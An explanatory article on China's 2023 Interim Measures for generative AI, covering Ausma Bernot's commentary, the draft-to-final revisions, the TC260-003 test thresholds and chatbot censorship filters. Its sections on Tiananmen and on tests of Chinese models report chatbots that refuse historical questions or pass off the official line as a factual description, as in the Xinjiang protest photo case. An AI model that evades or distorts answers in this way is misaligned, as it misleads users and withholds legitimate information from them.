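# Ausma Bernot on China's 2023 rules for generative AI

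## Ausma Bernot and the rules under discussion

Ausma Bernot is a criminologist at Griffith University in Australia who studies surveillance technology and how China governs it. In November 2023 she co-wrote an article on how governments regulate artificial intelligence. It touched on China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023. Generative AI is software that produces text, images, audio, video or code on request. The best-known example at the time was ChatGPT, a chatbot from the American company OpenAI. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, led the drafting of the Interim Measures and issued them with six other agencies. Companies that offer generative AI to the public in mainland China must keep its output within political limits and meet other requirements on training data, labelling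 and registration.

Bernot's published comment on these rules is brief. Her views on regulating technology are much easier to find in her work on surveillance cameras.

### Career and research

Bernot completed her doctorate at Griffith in 2023, according to a profile by FST Media, an Australian technology publisher. Her thesis is about how surveillance technologies and the society around them affect each other. According to her profile at The Conversation, a website where academics write for general readers, the research "questions totalisation of surveillance in China". In other words, it questions the idea that the Chinese state watches everyone all the time.

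A biography from her student years describes the thesis slightly differently, as being about the conditions that allow surveillance to become total. The biography accompanies Bernot's *Double-speak as Resistance to LGBTQI+ Repression in China* (2022), an essay about people who find ways around surveillance. The essay opens with Bernot sending a rainbow emoji to an activist friend on WeChat, the Chinese messaging app. The friend's reply signals that she is ready to switch to an encrypted platform, where the two can talk.

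Before and during her doctorate, Bernot worked for forensic science and research organisations in several countries, mainly China, where she saw how provincial and national authorities govern technology. Most of her biographies list six years of this work, but one she supplied to a journal in 2021 lists seven, along with fluent Mandarin.

Her academic writing from this period concerns the state and its suppliers. *Transnational State-Corporate Symbiosis of Public Security* (Bernot 2022) is about China's exports of surveillance technology. In *Surveillance infrastructure in China*, Trevaskes and Bernot (2023) argued that ideology largely determines which behaviour the authorities regard as risky. When the AI article came out that November, Bernot was a postdoctoral fellow at Charles Sturt University's Australian Graduate School of Policing and Security. She has since returned to Griffith,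 where she lectures in technology and crime.

### The work on Chinese-made cameras

In February 2023, Australian government offices began removing more than 900 Chinese-made cameras, intercoms, entry systems and video recorders, which an audit had found in more than 250 departments and agencies. Most of the argument was about two manufacturers, Hikvision and Dahua, and whether footage could reach the Chinese state.

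Bernot took the worry seriously. She wrote in The Conversation that month that security laws China passed in 2017 can compel companies to hand over data, and that both firms work closely with the Communist Party and the government. She thought it would be hard to prove or disprove that they actually send data to Chinese intelligence agencies. She also noted that the two companies had over 60,000 camera networks in Australia, so the removal of 900 devices was very small by comparison. Her main complaint was that officials were looking for risk only from China, although other countries, including the United States, had also been linked to espionage through technology suppliers. She wanted rules for all critical data-collecting technology that every supplier would have to follow.

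Later that year Bernot and Marcus Smith, an associate professor of law, developed this further in the Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Regulating Chinese-Made CCTV Cameras in Australia*. They faulted the audit for not covering which models the offices had, how the devices protected data, and what vulnerabilities they contained. They thought a categorical ban might cost too much, so they set out narrower measures. Government and business could keep Chinese cameras away from sensitive activities, though Bernot and Smith conceded that this might not remove the risk of espionage. Parliament could strengthen privacy law, which they considered inadequate for facial recognition. Regulators could also stop organisations from quietly adding surveillance functions to ordinary cameras. As an example, they cited the convenience chain 7-Eleven, which had collected customers' facial images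 and faceprints without consent, in breach of Australian privacy principles. This can happen without a Chinese supplier, and Bernot and Smith expected clear rules of this kind to help keep politics out of the matter.

By 2025 Bernot had technical findings to cite, and in China Observers' *The Invisible Risks of Insecure Chinese Surveillance Cameras* she reported that Hikvision and Dahua products were easy to exploit and that the companies were slow to fix reported flaws. She welcomed the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which requires manufacturers of connected devices, wherever they are based, to design for security and supply regular updates. Geopolitics is more prominent here than in her earlier articles. Bernot cites Beijing's support for the manufacturers, and China's part in helping Russia evade sanctions, as reasons for urgency. She wants the legal test to be the security of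 the product, but she treats its origin as one factor that can make the risks more serious.

All three articles are about cameras and the data they collect. Bernot does not apply their arguments to chatbots.

### The 2023 commentary

Bernot wrote the AI article, *Who will write the rules for AI?*, with Fan Yang, then a research fellow at Melbourne Law School. The Conversation published it on 8 November 2023, in the week after Britain hosted the first international summit on AI safety. Yang and Bernot (2023) describe AI regulation as a race against foreign influence. They argue that governments share some interests: all want the technology to develop, and 28 countries, including China and the United States, had just pledged at the summit to cooperate on safety. But each government also sees AI as a source of wealth, security and international standing, and Yang and Bernot expect the resulting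 rivalry to hinder any binding global agreement. They add that regulation can favour large incumbents, since smaller companies may lack the resources to comply.

Only part of the article is about China. Yang and Bernot observe that China has regulated AI one aspect at a time, starting with recommendation algorithms, then deepfakes, then generative AI. This is the article's only reference to the generative AI rules. Yang and Bernot see an advantage in this method, because officials gain experience with each regulation and can write another when a new risk appears. But they also think companies may find ways around a rule that defines its technology narrowly.

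Matt Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, had already made the first of these points in July. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, Sheehan (2023) wrote that Chinese regulators were "steadily building up their bureaucratic know-how and regulatory capacity", and Yang and Bernot use nearly the same words. They probably drew on Sheehan, so these should not count as two independent findings. Yang and Bernot mention workarounds in a single sentence of warning and give no example.

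Yang and Bernot do not discuss the political content of the rules, what a company must do to comply, or the differences between the draft and the final text. Searches of The Conversation, Australian Outlook, Griffith University's sites, The Diplomat, the Lowy Interpreter and press interviews turned up no other comment by Bernot on the Interim Measures. The searches were not exhaustive, and an interview or conference talk may well exist.

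### The two earlier sets of rules

The sequence that Yang and Bernot describe began with news feeds. The CAC specialises in controlling online content. According to Sheehan, the Communist Party's interest in algorithms dates from 2017, when it turned against the news apps of the technology company ByteDance. The apps used algorithms instead of editors to choose what each user saw, and the party saw this as a threat to its power to set the public agenda.

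The regulation that followed, which the CAC and three other agencies issued on 31 December 2021, requires platforms to intervene manually in lists of trending topics to reflect official priorities. Its scope grew well beyond that purpose as it passed through the bureaucracy. The drafters added protections for workers because journalists and academics had documented the dangerous schedules that algorithms set for food delivery riders. They also barred excessive price discrimination and gave users the right to switch recommendations off.

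The algorithm registry turned out to be the most important part for generative AI. It covers algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise the public. A developer must tell the CAC how it trained and deployed the algorithm, including which datasets it used, and must complete a security assessment of the algorithm. The CAC then publishes a shortened version of the filing. Both later regulations reuse the registry, which gives some support to the claim that Chinese officials learn from one rule to the next.

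The second regulation dealt with deepfakes, which are realistic but artificial images, video or speech. Its official subject is "deep synthesis", a less alarming name promoted by the technology company Tencent. The CAC and two ministries issued the text on 25 November 2022, and it took effect on 10 January 2023, as *Regulators Target Deepfakes* reported. Providers must register users under their real names and put a conspicuous label on synthetic content that might mislead the public. They must also keep synthetic content in line with what the regulation calls "the correct political direction".

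OpenAI released ChatGPT five days after the CAC issued those rules. It passed 100 million users within two months, according to the Georgetown Security Studies Review's *From ChatGPT to ChatCCP*, and Chinese regulators warned domestic companies against launching anything similar, for fear that it would spread American "disinformation". China banned ChatGPT, Teng (2023) reported for the Hong Kong Free Press, while Chinese companies hurried to build their own versions. The search company Baidu released its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023, at first to only about 650 business customers, according to Fortune (2023).

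China already had rules for such products. Sheehan points out that the deep synthesis regulation technically covered most forms of generative AI, and that the next draft dealt with almost the same things, with more attention to text and training data. This overlap in definitions counts somewhat against the worry about workarounds, because a company that avoids one regulation is likely to fall under another. But it suggests a different problem, that one product may have to satisfy several regulations at once.

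### From the April draft to the Interim Measures

The CAC released its draft on 11 April 2023 and took public comments until 10 May, according to *How will China's Generative AI Regulations Shape the Future?*, a forum run by DigiChina, a Stanford University project on Chinese technology policy. A CAC meeting approved the measures on 23 May, according to the preamble translated in Digital Watch's *Interim Measures for the Administration of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*. If the text did not change after that meeting, the CAC finished its considerable revisions within thirteen days of the end of the consultation. Most analysts judged the final version milder than the draft.

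China published the rules on 13 July, the date given in Inside Privacy's *Key Takeaways from China's Finalized Generative Artificial Intelligence Measures* (2023). Some accounts, including one by the law firm Harris Sliwoski (2023), give 10 July, the date on the order. Six agencies signed the order with the CAC: the National Development and Reform Commission, which does economic planning; the ministries of education, science, industry and public security; and the broadcasting regulator.

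The generative AI rules went from public draft to final text in only three months, compared with four for the recommendation rules and ten for the deep synthesis rules. Sheehan's paper came out on 10 July with an analysis of the April draft, and within days it needed a note that a much less restrictive version had replaced that draft.

The word "interim" in the title translates the Chinese *zanxing*, which can also mean "provisional", but the rules are still mandatory. The law firm Slaughter and May, in *Full steam ahead* (2023), took the word as a hint that the CAC might revise the text, but still told clients to start preparing for compliance. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* describes the measures as a binding national regulation that ranks below a law. The national legislature passes laws, but ministries and agencies like the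 CAC can issue these lower-ranking regulations on their own authority, which is much of the reason they can move so fast.

China has not passed the general AI law that it announced in June 2023 it would prepare. Observers expected a first draft in late 2024, so it was natural in 2023 to suppose that the Interim Measures would fill a gap until that law arrived. In 2026 DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China* still reported that the country had no single AI law, and it listed the measures, which contain no expiry date, among the rules in force.

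The CAC has continued to use the label. In late 2025 it published draft "interim measures" for AI systems that can pass as human, with comments open until 25 January 2026. *China*, a report by the German technology news site heise online, attributed the choice of form to haste. The CAC and four other agencies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, according to *Love, Simulated*, Roeingh's (2026) essay on the regulation of AI companions. The final version also has the word "provisional" in its title.

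## The duty to uphold socialist core values

Article 4 of the Interim Measures begins with a duty to uphold the "socialist core values", twelve words that the Communist Party adopted at its national congress in November 2012. Official texts list four as goals for the country (prosperity, democracy, civility and harmony), four for society (freedom, equality, justice and the rule of law) and four for individual citizens (patriotism, dedication, integrity and friendship). The party decides what the words mean, so "democracy" here means a system under the party's leadership, without competitive national elections.

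### The two versions of Article 4

The April draft required generated content to "reflect the Socialist Core Values", as translated in DigiChina's *Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Comment)* (2023). Taken literally, this would have required even a chatbot's noodle recipe to express those values. The final version, as translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), requires those who provide or use a service to "uphold" the values, so a recipe with no political content would comply.

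After stating the values, both versions prohibit specific content, covering subversion of the state, overthrow of the socialist system, separatism, terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, obscenity and false information. The CAC dropped the draft's ban on content that "may upset economic order or social order", which might have covered a gloomy forecast for house prices. But it added bans on harming national security, the nation's image and social stability, and these terms are hardly more precise. It also presented the list as examples of what laws and administrative regulations already prohibit. A company can therefore look to older law for the meaning of each item, although the list remains open-ended.

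Fortune divided the prohibitions into those that protect citizens, such as the bans on promoting terrorism and pornography, and those that entrench government control. Most countries restrict terrorist propaganda, obscenity or incitement to hatred in some form, and many punish attempts to overthrow the government by force. Protection for "the socialist system" goes further by shielding one political order from peaceful opponents as well as violent ones. The ban on separatism also covers peaceful opponents, whereas in Britain a party that wants Scottish independence can campaign for it and govern Scotland. The ban on harming the nation's image most clearly serves the party-state, since accurate reporting can cause such harm.

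Even the familiar categories can be broader in China than their names suggest. A 2017 regulation in Xinjiang, where most Uyghurs live, listed face veils and "abnormal" beards as signs of extremism. However, the Carnegie Endowment (2023) found that the April draft of the AI rules combined an obvious intention to strengthen government control over information with privacy and transparency requirements of the kind that people often associate with democratic values.

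### Turning values into test questions

Nobody can approve all of a language model's answers in advance, as a newspaper editor can approve an article, because the model composes a new answer each time and a small change in the question can change the answer. Words like "harmony" are also too vague for an engineer to judge whether a particular answer is acceptable. Three days after the CAC released the draft, Irene Zhang (2023), in *China's New AI Regulations*, asked whether the clause was enforceable, under the line "Let's just treat it as a beautiful vision for humanity." Lilian Edwards, a law professor at Newcastle University, told Tech Monitor that such goals were "clearly not fully operationable", but added that companies could not disregard them because officials had already taken enforcement action under the equally vague rules on recommendation algorithms.

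National Technical Committee 260, which writes China's cybersecurity standards, did much to make the clause usable by releasing TC260-003 on 29 February 2024. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University published the English text as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). Baidu, Alibaba Cloud and Huawei Cloud helped to draft the document, along with universities and state agencies. Companies that register a service assess it against the document, or hire someone to do so, and submit the report.

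TC260-003 lists 31 risks in five groups. The first group, content that violates the socialist core values, has eight entries. Seven repeat the prohibitions in Article 4 almost word for word, and the eighth covers anything else that the law bans. None of the twelve values is on the list, so in practice a model upholds them if it avoids the prohibited content. The second group, discrimination, has nine entries. The other three groups cover commercial violations, harm to individuals and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

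In April 2025 the authorities issued a national standard based on this document, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November. The "T" marks it as a recommended standard. CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) is the translation. Most of the numbers carried over:

| Requirement | TC260-003 (2024) | GB/T 45654-2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Data source | Reject if over 5% of its content is illegal or "unhealthy" | Same |
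| Manual check of training data | At least 4,000 samples, 96% acceptable | Same, for each type of data |
| Automated check of training data | At least 10% of the data, 98% acceptable | Same, for each type of data |
| Keyword library | At least 10,000 keywords | Same, in a reference appendix |
| General question bank | At least 2,000 questions | Same, in a reference appendix |
| Answers free of the 31 risks | At least 90% | Same |
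| Questions to refuse | Bank of at least 500; model refuses at least 95% | Bank of at least 500; main text requires refusal without giving a rate |
| Questions to answer | Bank of at least 500; model refuses at most 5% | Bank of at least 500; main text requires answers without giving a rate |

The 90% requirement applies to the whole sample of questions, so a model could in theory pass while failing about half of the political ones. Suppose a company builds a bank of 2,000 questions and includes only the recommended minimum of 50 on each of the eight core-values risks. Those 400 questions are a fifth of the bank, so a random sample of 1,000 contains about 200 of them. The model may give unsafe answers to 100 questions in the sample, and all 100 could be about core values.

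The refusal test in TC260-003 closes much of this gap. Testers ask the model at least 300 questions that it should refuse, and it may answer no more than 5% of them. They also ask at least 300 that it should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those. Each set is drawn from a question bank, and the bank of answerable questions must cover China's political system, history, ethnic groups and "heroic martyrs", the people whom the state honours for dying in its service. A chatbot that refused all questions about Chinese politics would therefore fail. But the company writes both banks, so it has a good deal of choice over which political questions count as answerable.

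### A question about Tiananmen

Suppose a user in China asks a chatbot, "What happened in Tiananmen Square in 1989?" In June of that year, Chinese troops killed hundreds of people, and possibly thousands, while clearing pro-democracy protesters from central Beijing. TC260-003 does not mention the crackdown, so companies have to work out for themselves that it falls under headings such as harming the image of the state.

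Much of the answer depends on decisions the company makes before the user types anything. The Interim Measures require training data to come from "lawful sources", which Global Voices interprets in *China is rushing to develop its AI-powered censorship system* (2025) as excluding whatever the authorities censor. TC260-003 explicitly rules out information that China blocks under its cybersecurity laws and policies, which would include a blocked foreign newspaper's account of the shootings. The 2025 standard's section on data sources no longer has that clause, but companies must still filter all their data for illegal and unhealthy content, using methods such as keywords, classification models and human checks. Some accounts of 1989 may survive because the manual check allows problems in up to 4% of the sample.

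Filtering can also affect answers on subjects that nobody thought to block. Mind Matters (2023) cites research in which an algorithm trained on Chinese-language Wikipedia associated "democracy" more closely with positive words than one trained on Baidu's encyclopedia, which is subject to Chinese censorship. A model can pick up such associations without being trained on a banned sentence or learning a rule about democracy.

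The company then trains the model further to adjust its behaviour, using examples that workers have labelled according to written rules for each of the 31 risks. The model may learn to decline the Tiananmen question or to give the official version, in which the events were a "political disturbance" that the government rightly ended.

Mind Matters describes a presentation by Qihoo 360, a Chinese internet security company, on how software checks each question for sensitive words before the model answers. If the software finds one, the chat disconnects. Otherwise the model writes an answer, and the software checks that too, disconnecting the chat if it finds a sensitive word. Human censors also review answers containing "risky words". According to the presentation, the company updates its list of sensitive words every ten minutes, while TC260-003 recommends updating such a list at least once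 a week.

Chinese internet users have long avoided some keywords by using substitutes, such as "May 35th" for 4 June, the date of the crackdown. Fergus Ryan, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), said in CIVICUS's *The State Is Using Generative AI to Engineer Reality Through Informational Gaslighting* (2026) that new expressions can get past automated filters for a while, but that Chinese technology companies employ thousands of reviewers to find the new terms.

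If the question gets through, the model may still refuse. Under TC260-003, it should refuse questions that are "obviously extreme" or that obviously try to induce illegal content, and answer all others normally. A plain question about a historical event is arguably neither, but a company has little to gain from testing that argument and can add the question to its bank of questions to refuse. A user who keeps trying may lose access, because TC260-003 calls for measures such as suspension after three illegal or unhealthy inputs in a row, or five in a day. The 2025 standard keeps the penalty but does not specify the number of inputs that triggers it.

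According to The Spectator's *China's socialist chatbots*, Baidu's chatbot, Ernie, refused a question about the Tiananmen massacre and repression in Xinjiang by replying, "Let's change the subject and start again." Users cannot tell from this reply whether a keyword filter or the model itself produced it. Ryan wants democratic governments to buy models only from suppliers that publish a log with a reason for each refusal, so that users can tell when a restriction is political.

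### Tests of Chinese models

ASPI, a think tank in Canberra, published the report *The party's AI* in December 2025. Ryan describes one of its tests in the CIVICUS interview. Researchers showed an Alibaba model a photograph of a protest against human rights violations in Xinjiang. The model described "individuals in a public setting holding signs with incorrect statements" and attributed the statements to "prejudice and lies". Ryan calls this "informational gaslighting".

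Because the model did not refuse, a test that counted only refusals would have recorded a normal answer, although the user received the government's opinion as a description of a photograph. This kind of response is useful to a company because it satisfies both the political prohibitions and the limit on refusing questions about China's system and history. Ryan also reports that Chinese models consistently label Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, a cult.

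One photograph cannot show how often Chinese models do this, or whether the Interim Measures caused it. The model may have learned the official position from Chinese text that the authorities had censored long before 2023. To separate these two possible causes, researchers would need to compare versions of a model from before and after the rules, or the raw model with the service that the public uses.

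The other main study, which covers policy as well as technology, is an October 2025 report by The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank that works with Vanderbilt University. It examines how governments and companies affect free expression through their control of generative AI. An article in Lawfare, apparently on the same research, compared how well the policies of six major AI powers protect free expression. China came last, far behind the other five, which included the United States, India and Brazil. The Interim Measures were part of the evidence. Because the ranking is based on policies, it doesn't measure how often a Chinese chatbot refuses a question or distorts an answer.

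The Strategist's *'AI safety' needs to mean safety from authoritarian abuse* (2025) introduces a broader complaint from ASPI. Silicon Valley's idea of "AI safety" covers chatbots that encourage crime or self-harm, but not abuse by governments. The Chinese standards define safety much more broadly. Under TC260-003, companies are to watch for AI that might deceive humans, copy itself or help make biological weapons, and harm to the state's image also counts as a safety risk. A Chinese company's high "safety" score could therefore mean, among other things, that its model is good at political censorship.

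### Room for leniency

Some analysts think the vague wording helps companies. The Carnegie Endowment judged that, read literally, the April draft would almost prohibit companies from deploying generative AI, but it saw signs in some articles that enforcement would be flexible. If no company can comply fully, regulators have to decide which failures matter, and they may decide that few do. In Teng's report, Jeremy Daum, a specialist in Chinese law at Yale, said that the strictest controls had given way to the promotion of development in the final version.

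Angela Huyue Zhang (2024) goes further in *The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, arguing that the Interim Measures and similar legislation offer the Chinese public little protection, and that they help the AI industry by conveying information and coordinating those involved. On this view, foreign commentators have paid too much attention to the restrictions.

The texts give this argument some support. Article 3 of the Interim Measures provides for "tolerant and cautious" management of generative AI. Under TC260-003, a company that misses a requirement can show that another method achieves the same effect, or explain how it plans to comply later. The company's report then records that it has "partially" met the requirements. In its introduction to the 2025 standard, CSET also doubts how far the authorities can enforce the stricter provisions while Chinese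 companies compete so hard and replace their models so quickly.

But officials can be lenient with a company about its paperwork and training data and still forbid any discussion of the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown. They can also withdraw that leniency at their discretion, and a company that cannot predict when they will do so has good reason to block more than the rules require. The limit on refusals applies only to questions that the company itself has chosen as safe to answer.

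## Provider duties and how they were softened

Nearly every duty in the Interim Measures falls on the "provider", meaning any organisation or person that offers a generative AI service. This includes a company that supplies its model through an application programming interface (API), which lets another company's software send the model questions and receive answers. Between April and July 2023 the CAC relaxed much of what it had planned to require of providers, but it also added some duties, mostly about reporting to the authorities.

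| Matter | April draft | Interim Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Art. 2: services to the public; in one translation, also research and development | Art. 2: services to the public; research and internal use exempt |
| Responsibility for output | Art. 5: as producer of the generated content | Art. 9: as producer of "online information content" |
| Accuracy of output | Art. 4(4): must be true and accurate | Art. 4(5): effective measures to increase accuracy |
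| Training data | Art. 7: lawful sources; provider ensures accuracy | Art. 7: lawful sources; effective measures to increase accuracy |
| User identity | Art. 9: real identity required | No provision |
| Personal information | Arts. 5, 11, 13: no profiling of users | Arts. 9, 11: no ban on profiling; no unnecessary collection |
| Overuse and addiction | Art. 10: protect all users | Art. 10: protect minors |
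| Labelling | Art. 16: follow the deep synthesis rules | Art. 12: same |
| Complaints | Art. 13: set up a mechanism | Art. 15: also publish the procedure and time limits |
| Banned content | Arts. 13, 15: stop and filter it; retrain within three months | Art. 14: promptly stop, remove and correct it; report it |
| Security assessment and algorithm filing | Art. 6: all public services | Art. 17: services that could influence opinion or mobilise the public |
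| Penalty where other laws set none | Art. 20: warning, suspension or termination, fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Art. 21: warning, order to correct, suspension |
| Support for development | Art. 3 | Arts. 3, 5, 6 |

### Which services the rules cover

MERICS, a German institute that researches China, considered the exemption in Article 2 the most important change. Its paper *China’s censors back down on generative AI* explains that the rules no longer cover any research and development, or models that the public cannot use, such as those for medical diagnosis or factory automation.

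How much the final version narrowed the draft's scope depends partly on the translation. In *Translation*, the English version by Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023), the draft applies to research and development as well as to public services. The legal researchers Sun and Zeng call that translation misleading in *Unveiling China's Generative AI Regulation*. They read the Chinese as covering developers only if they also serve the public. If they are right, the draft never covered a laboratory that kept its model to itself, and the final version mostly confirmed this. The final version still gave companies some certainty, because the draft had left it unclear whether a service licensed to one firm for internal use counted as public.

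The final version doesn't define "the public" either. The law professors Abiri and Huang (2023), in *A Red Flag?*, point out that elsewhere in Chinese law the public can include companies, as long as the customers are not fixed in advance. A supplier that sells to any business might therefore be covered. But Sun and Zeng, in *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, report that an expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account supported exempting internal use and the supply of generative AI from one organisation to another.

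### Responsibility for output and accuracy

Both the draft and the final rules treat the provider as the producer of what its model writes, even though a user's question prompts each answer. The draft used a new, undefined term for this role. The final version uses a term from the CAC's 2019 rules on online content, which bar producers from creating illegal information and require them to take measures against material that is merely "harmful", such as exaggerated headlines and gossip about scandals. Sun and Zeng doubt that the term suits a chatbot company and expect its meaning to become clearer only when the CAC investigates such a company.

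Article 9 also requires providers to sign service agreements with registered users. An agreement can divide some of the responsibility, but in Sun and Zeng's reading it cannot transfer all of it to the user.

The CAC dropped its earlier demand that companies ensure all their training data was accurate and every answer was true. No company could have met it, because language models learn from billions of pieces of text, much of it from the open internet, and they sometimes invent facts. The final version requires "effective measures" to increase the accuracy of both the data and the answers.

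Lawyers disagree about how much this eases providers' duties. Zhang sees a move towards a negligence standard, under which a provider is liable only if it was careless. Sun and Zeng also think the duty now concerns the provider's conduct more than the result. Zeng worked as Zhang's research assistant, however, so the two readings may not be independent. Abiri and Huang argue that Chinese law usually judges whether measures are "effective" by their results. They cite the law on noise pollution, which obliges anyone who makes noise to take effective measures to reduce it. They also note that the Interim Measures contain no exemption for a provider that took sufficient care.

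Even if Abiri and Huang are right, a provider now has to show improvement rather than the perfection the draft demanded, and they accept that the standard has become relative. But "effective measures" does not qualify the ban on prohibited political content in Article 4. A provider can point to its efforts to improve accuracy if its chatbot gets the date of a battle wrong, but the text gives that defence much less support if the chatbot calls for Tibetan independence.

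### Training data and personal information

Both versions require providers to use lawful sources of training data, respect intellectual property, and have either consent or another legal basis for using personal information. Zhang notes that the final version does not define what infringes intellectual property in training, which leaves the question to courts or later legislation. The final version adds that foundation models, the large general models on which companies build their products, must also come from lawful sources, so a company that builds on someone else's model has to check where that model came from.

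The rules on users' data became looser in some places and tighter in others. The draft banned providers from profiling users based on what they typed, and from sharing that input with others unless another law provided for it. The final version drops the ban on profiling and forbids only illegal sharing. AGORA's text of the final version also bars providers from collecting unnecessary personal information and lets people request access to their data or a copy of it. The draft mentioned only requests to correct, delete or mask it.

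Removing the identity check was probably a small win in practice for technology companies and privacy advocates, though Abiri and Huang describe it as a clear one. The draft had only repeated a requirement from the Cybersecurity Law, and the deep synthesis regulation still requires real-name registration.

### Banned content and penalties

Under the draft, a provider that discovered banned content had three months to retrain its model or otherwise prevent the content from appearing again. Zhang thinks removing this deadline could be an immense relief because training is expensive. Yet Article 14 still lists retraining among the ways to correct a model, and it requires providers to act "promptly", which a strict official could take to mean less than three months.

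Providers must also report illegal content to the authorities, which the draft did not require. The draft required providers to suspend or cut off users who broke the law or breached business ethics, for example by creating spam. The final version covers only illegal activity and allows milder responses, such as a warning. But providers must keep records and report the matter, so a user who keeps an account may still come to the attention of the police.

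Inspections may also have become more intrusive. Sun and Zeng think Article 19 obliges companies to hand over their actual training data and algorithms, whereas the draft asked for descriptions. The article requires "necessary technical, data, and other supports and assistance", which a company could interpret more narrowly. Inspectors must now keep trade secrets and personal information confidential.

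The fine matters less than its prominence in news reports suggests. Teng put the maximum at US$13,824, a trivial sum for a company like Baidu. It would have applied only where no other law set a penalty, and only if the provider refused to correct the problem or the case was serious. The authorities can still suspend a service, which would cost a large company far more, and impose fines under other laws. Under the privacy law that Abiri and Huang cite, for instance, a company that mishandles personal information and refuses to correct the problem faces a fine of up to one million yuan.

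### An app built on another company's model

Suppose a small company's homework app sends pupils' questions through an API to a large technology company's model, and one answer urges Taiwan to declare independence.

Under the April draft, both companies are responsible for the passage. The small company is responsible because it offers the service, and the developer because Article 5 includes anyone who supplies an API that lets others generate text. Both must stop the model from producing such content, filter any that appears and, within three months, prevent it from recurring. The small company can add a filter, but it can't retrain a model it doesn't control. Sun and Zeng expected such companies to use contracts to pass the risk to the developer. This would be harder with a free open-source model, which may include changes by many contributors and have no full record of its training data.

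Under the Interim Measures, the small company is still a provider and is responsible for the text as its producer. It must promptly stop and remove the passage, correct the problem and report it. In practice, it would probably block the topic and ask the model's owner for a fix. If the pupil had deliberately got the model to write something illegal, the company might also have to report the pupil.

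The large company's position is less certain. Article 22 still counts an API supplier as a provider, and Abiri and Huang say the supplier is liable for what its model returns. The company could argue that it served another business, not the public, and cite the expert opinion on the CAC's WeChat account. That argument would be stronger for a model made for one client than for an API open to any company that signs up.

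The draft would have required a security assessment and algorithm filing before the app launched. Article 17 of the final rules requires them only if the service could influence public opinion or mobilise people. A general chatbot almost certainly qualifies, while Abiri and Huang suggest that a tool only for planning travel might not. The homework app falls between these. Article 17 also does not specify which company must file when two provide a service together. The CAC later reduced the problem in practice by letting apps that call an already filed model complete a simpler registration with a local office.

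### Why the CAC softened the draft

Several changes match what Chinese critics had requested. Seven scholars wanted the security assessment to apply only to services that could really influence opinion, as Article 17 now provides. Industry representatives doubted that anyone could guarantee the accuracy of data from the open internet. Abiri and Huang describe a seminar where scholars, often with links to industry, asked for simpler identity checks and less specific rules on training data. Sun and Zeng list Baidu, Xiaomi and SenseTime among the companies whose views appear to have influenced the revision.

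One critic, Wang Liming, who helped draft China's civil code, proposed reducing or removing liability for flaws that current technology cannot avoid, as the law does in some medical cases. The Interim Measures contain no such clause. On the whole, industry won concessions on accuracy, paperwork and deadlines, but not on political content.

Zhang emphasises the economy. A crackdown on technology companies between 2020 and 2022 had erased more than $1 trillion of their market value, and by June 2023 over 20% of young people were unemployed. The government needed investors to believe that the crackdown was over. In September 2023, after complaints from businesses, the CAC proposed looser rules on sending data abroad, which supports this explanation. But a weak economy only explains why officials wanted to relax regulation in general, not why they changed these particular clauses.

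MERICS and Jeremy Daum, the Yale specialist whom Teng quotes, point to competition with the United States. American export controls had restricted China's access to advanced chips since October 2022, and MERICS notes that the CAC had rarely regulated a field with so much geopolitical rivalry. Daum writes more tentatively that the shift "might be viewed" as a sign that Beijing believes in an AI race.

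Rivalry between agencies is harder to test because the negotiations were private. The CAC issued the draft alone, but six other agencies also signed the final version. Zhang infers a compromise in which supporters of AI development prevailed, and names the science ministry, the industry ministry and the National Development and Reform Commission as counterweights to the CAC. The final version also cites the Law on Scientific and Technological Progress, which the science ministry oversees, as a legal basis.

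Joint signatures are weak evidence by themselves, since the industry ministry had already signed the rules on recommendation algorithms and deep synthesis. The science ministry and the planning commission had signed neither, so their signatures on the 2023 rules are better evidence for Zhang's account. The ministries may also have passed on the industry's views, since research institutes linked to the industry ministry commented on the draft. None of these explanations accounts for the new duties to report content and users, which look more like the CAC's own priorities.

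The promises of support for industry also fit Zhang's account. The draft already backed "indigenous innovation", but Articles 5 and 6 of the final version add shared computing resources, public training data and cooperation between companies and universities. The articles only "encourage" and "promote" these measures, so companies cannot demand them. In Zhang's view, the final version is a signal that reassures investors and entrepreneurs and discourages agencies and courts from being strict.

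### Filing and enforcement

By 4 September 2023, less than three weeks after the rules took effect, eleven companies had reportedly completed their algorithm filings and received approval to offer services to the public. Sun and Zeng caution that some may have filed voluntarily to avoid trouble later. The approval suggests that filing involved more than notifying the regulator. Zhang regards the security assessment before launch as a licensing requirement, and wrote in 2024 that no other country had such a requirement for these services.

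According to the CAC, 302 generative AI services had completed filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them during that year, and the total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Another 105 apps that used filed models completed the simpler local registration in 2024.

These figures are hard to reconcile with Abiri and Huang's main conclusion that China had deliberately chosen to slow generative AI down. Abiri and Huang are right that the rules give companies strong reasons for caution, and the filing totals leave out companies that gave up or never applied. But a regulator that wanted a slowdown could have approved far fewer services. MERICS's prediction that the rules would not kill innovation has held up better.

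The authorities have been much less patient with services outside the system. Two weeks before the Interim Measures took effect, Apple removed more than a hundred ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese store on official orders. In April 2025 the CAC began a campaign against the misuse of AI, and its targets included services that had skipped filing or registration. By June the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 3,500 AI products and that over 960,000 pieces of illegal or harmful content had been removed. The campaign also covered other problems, such as apps that digitally undress people in photographs, so the totals do not show how often officials enforced the Interim Measures.

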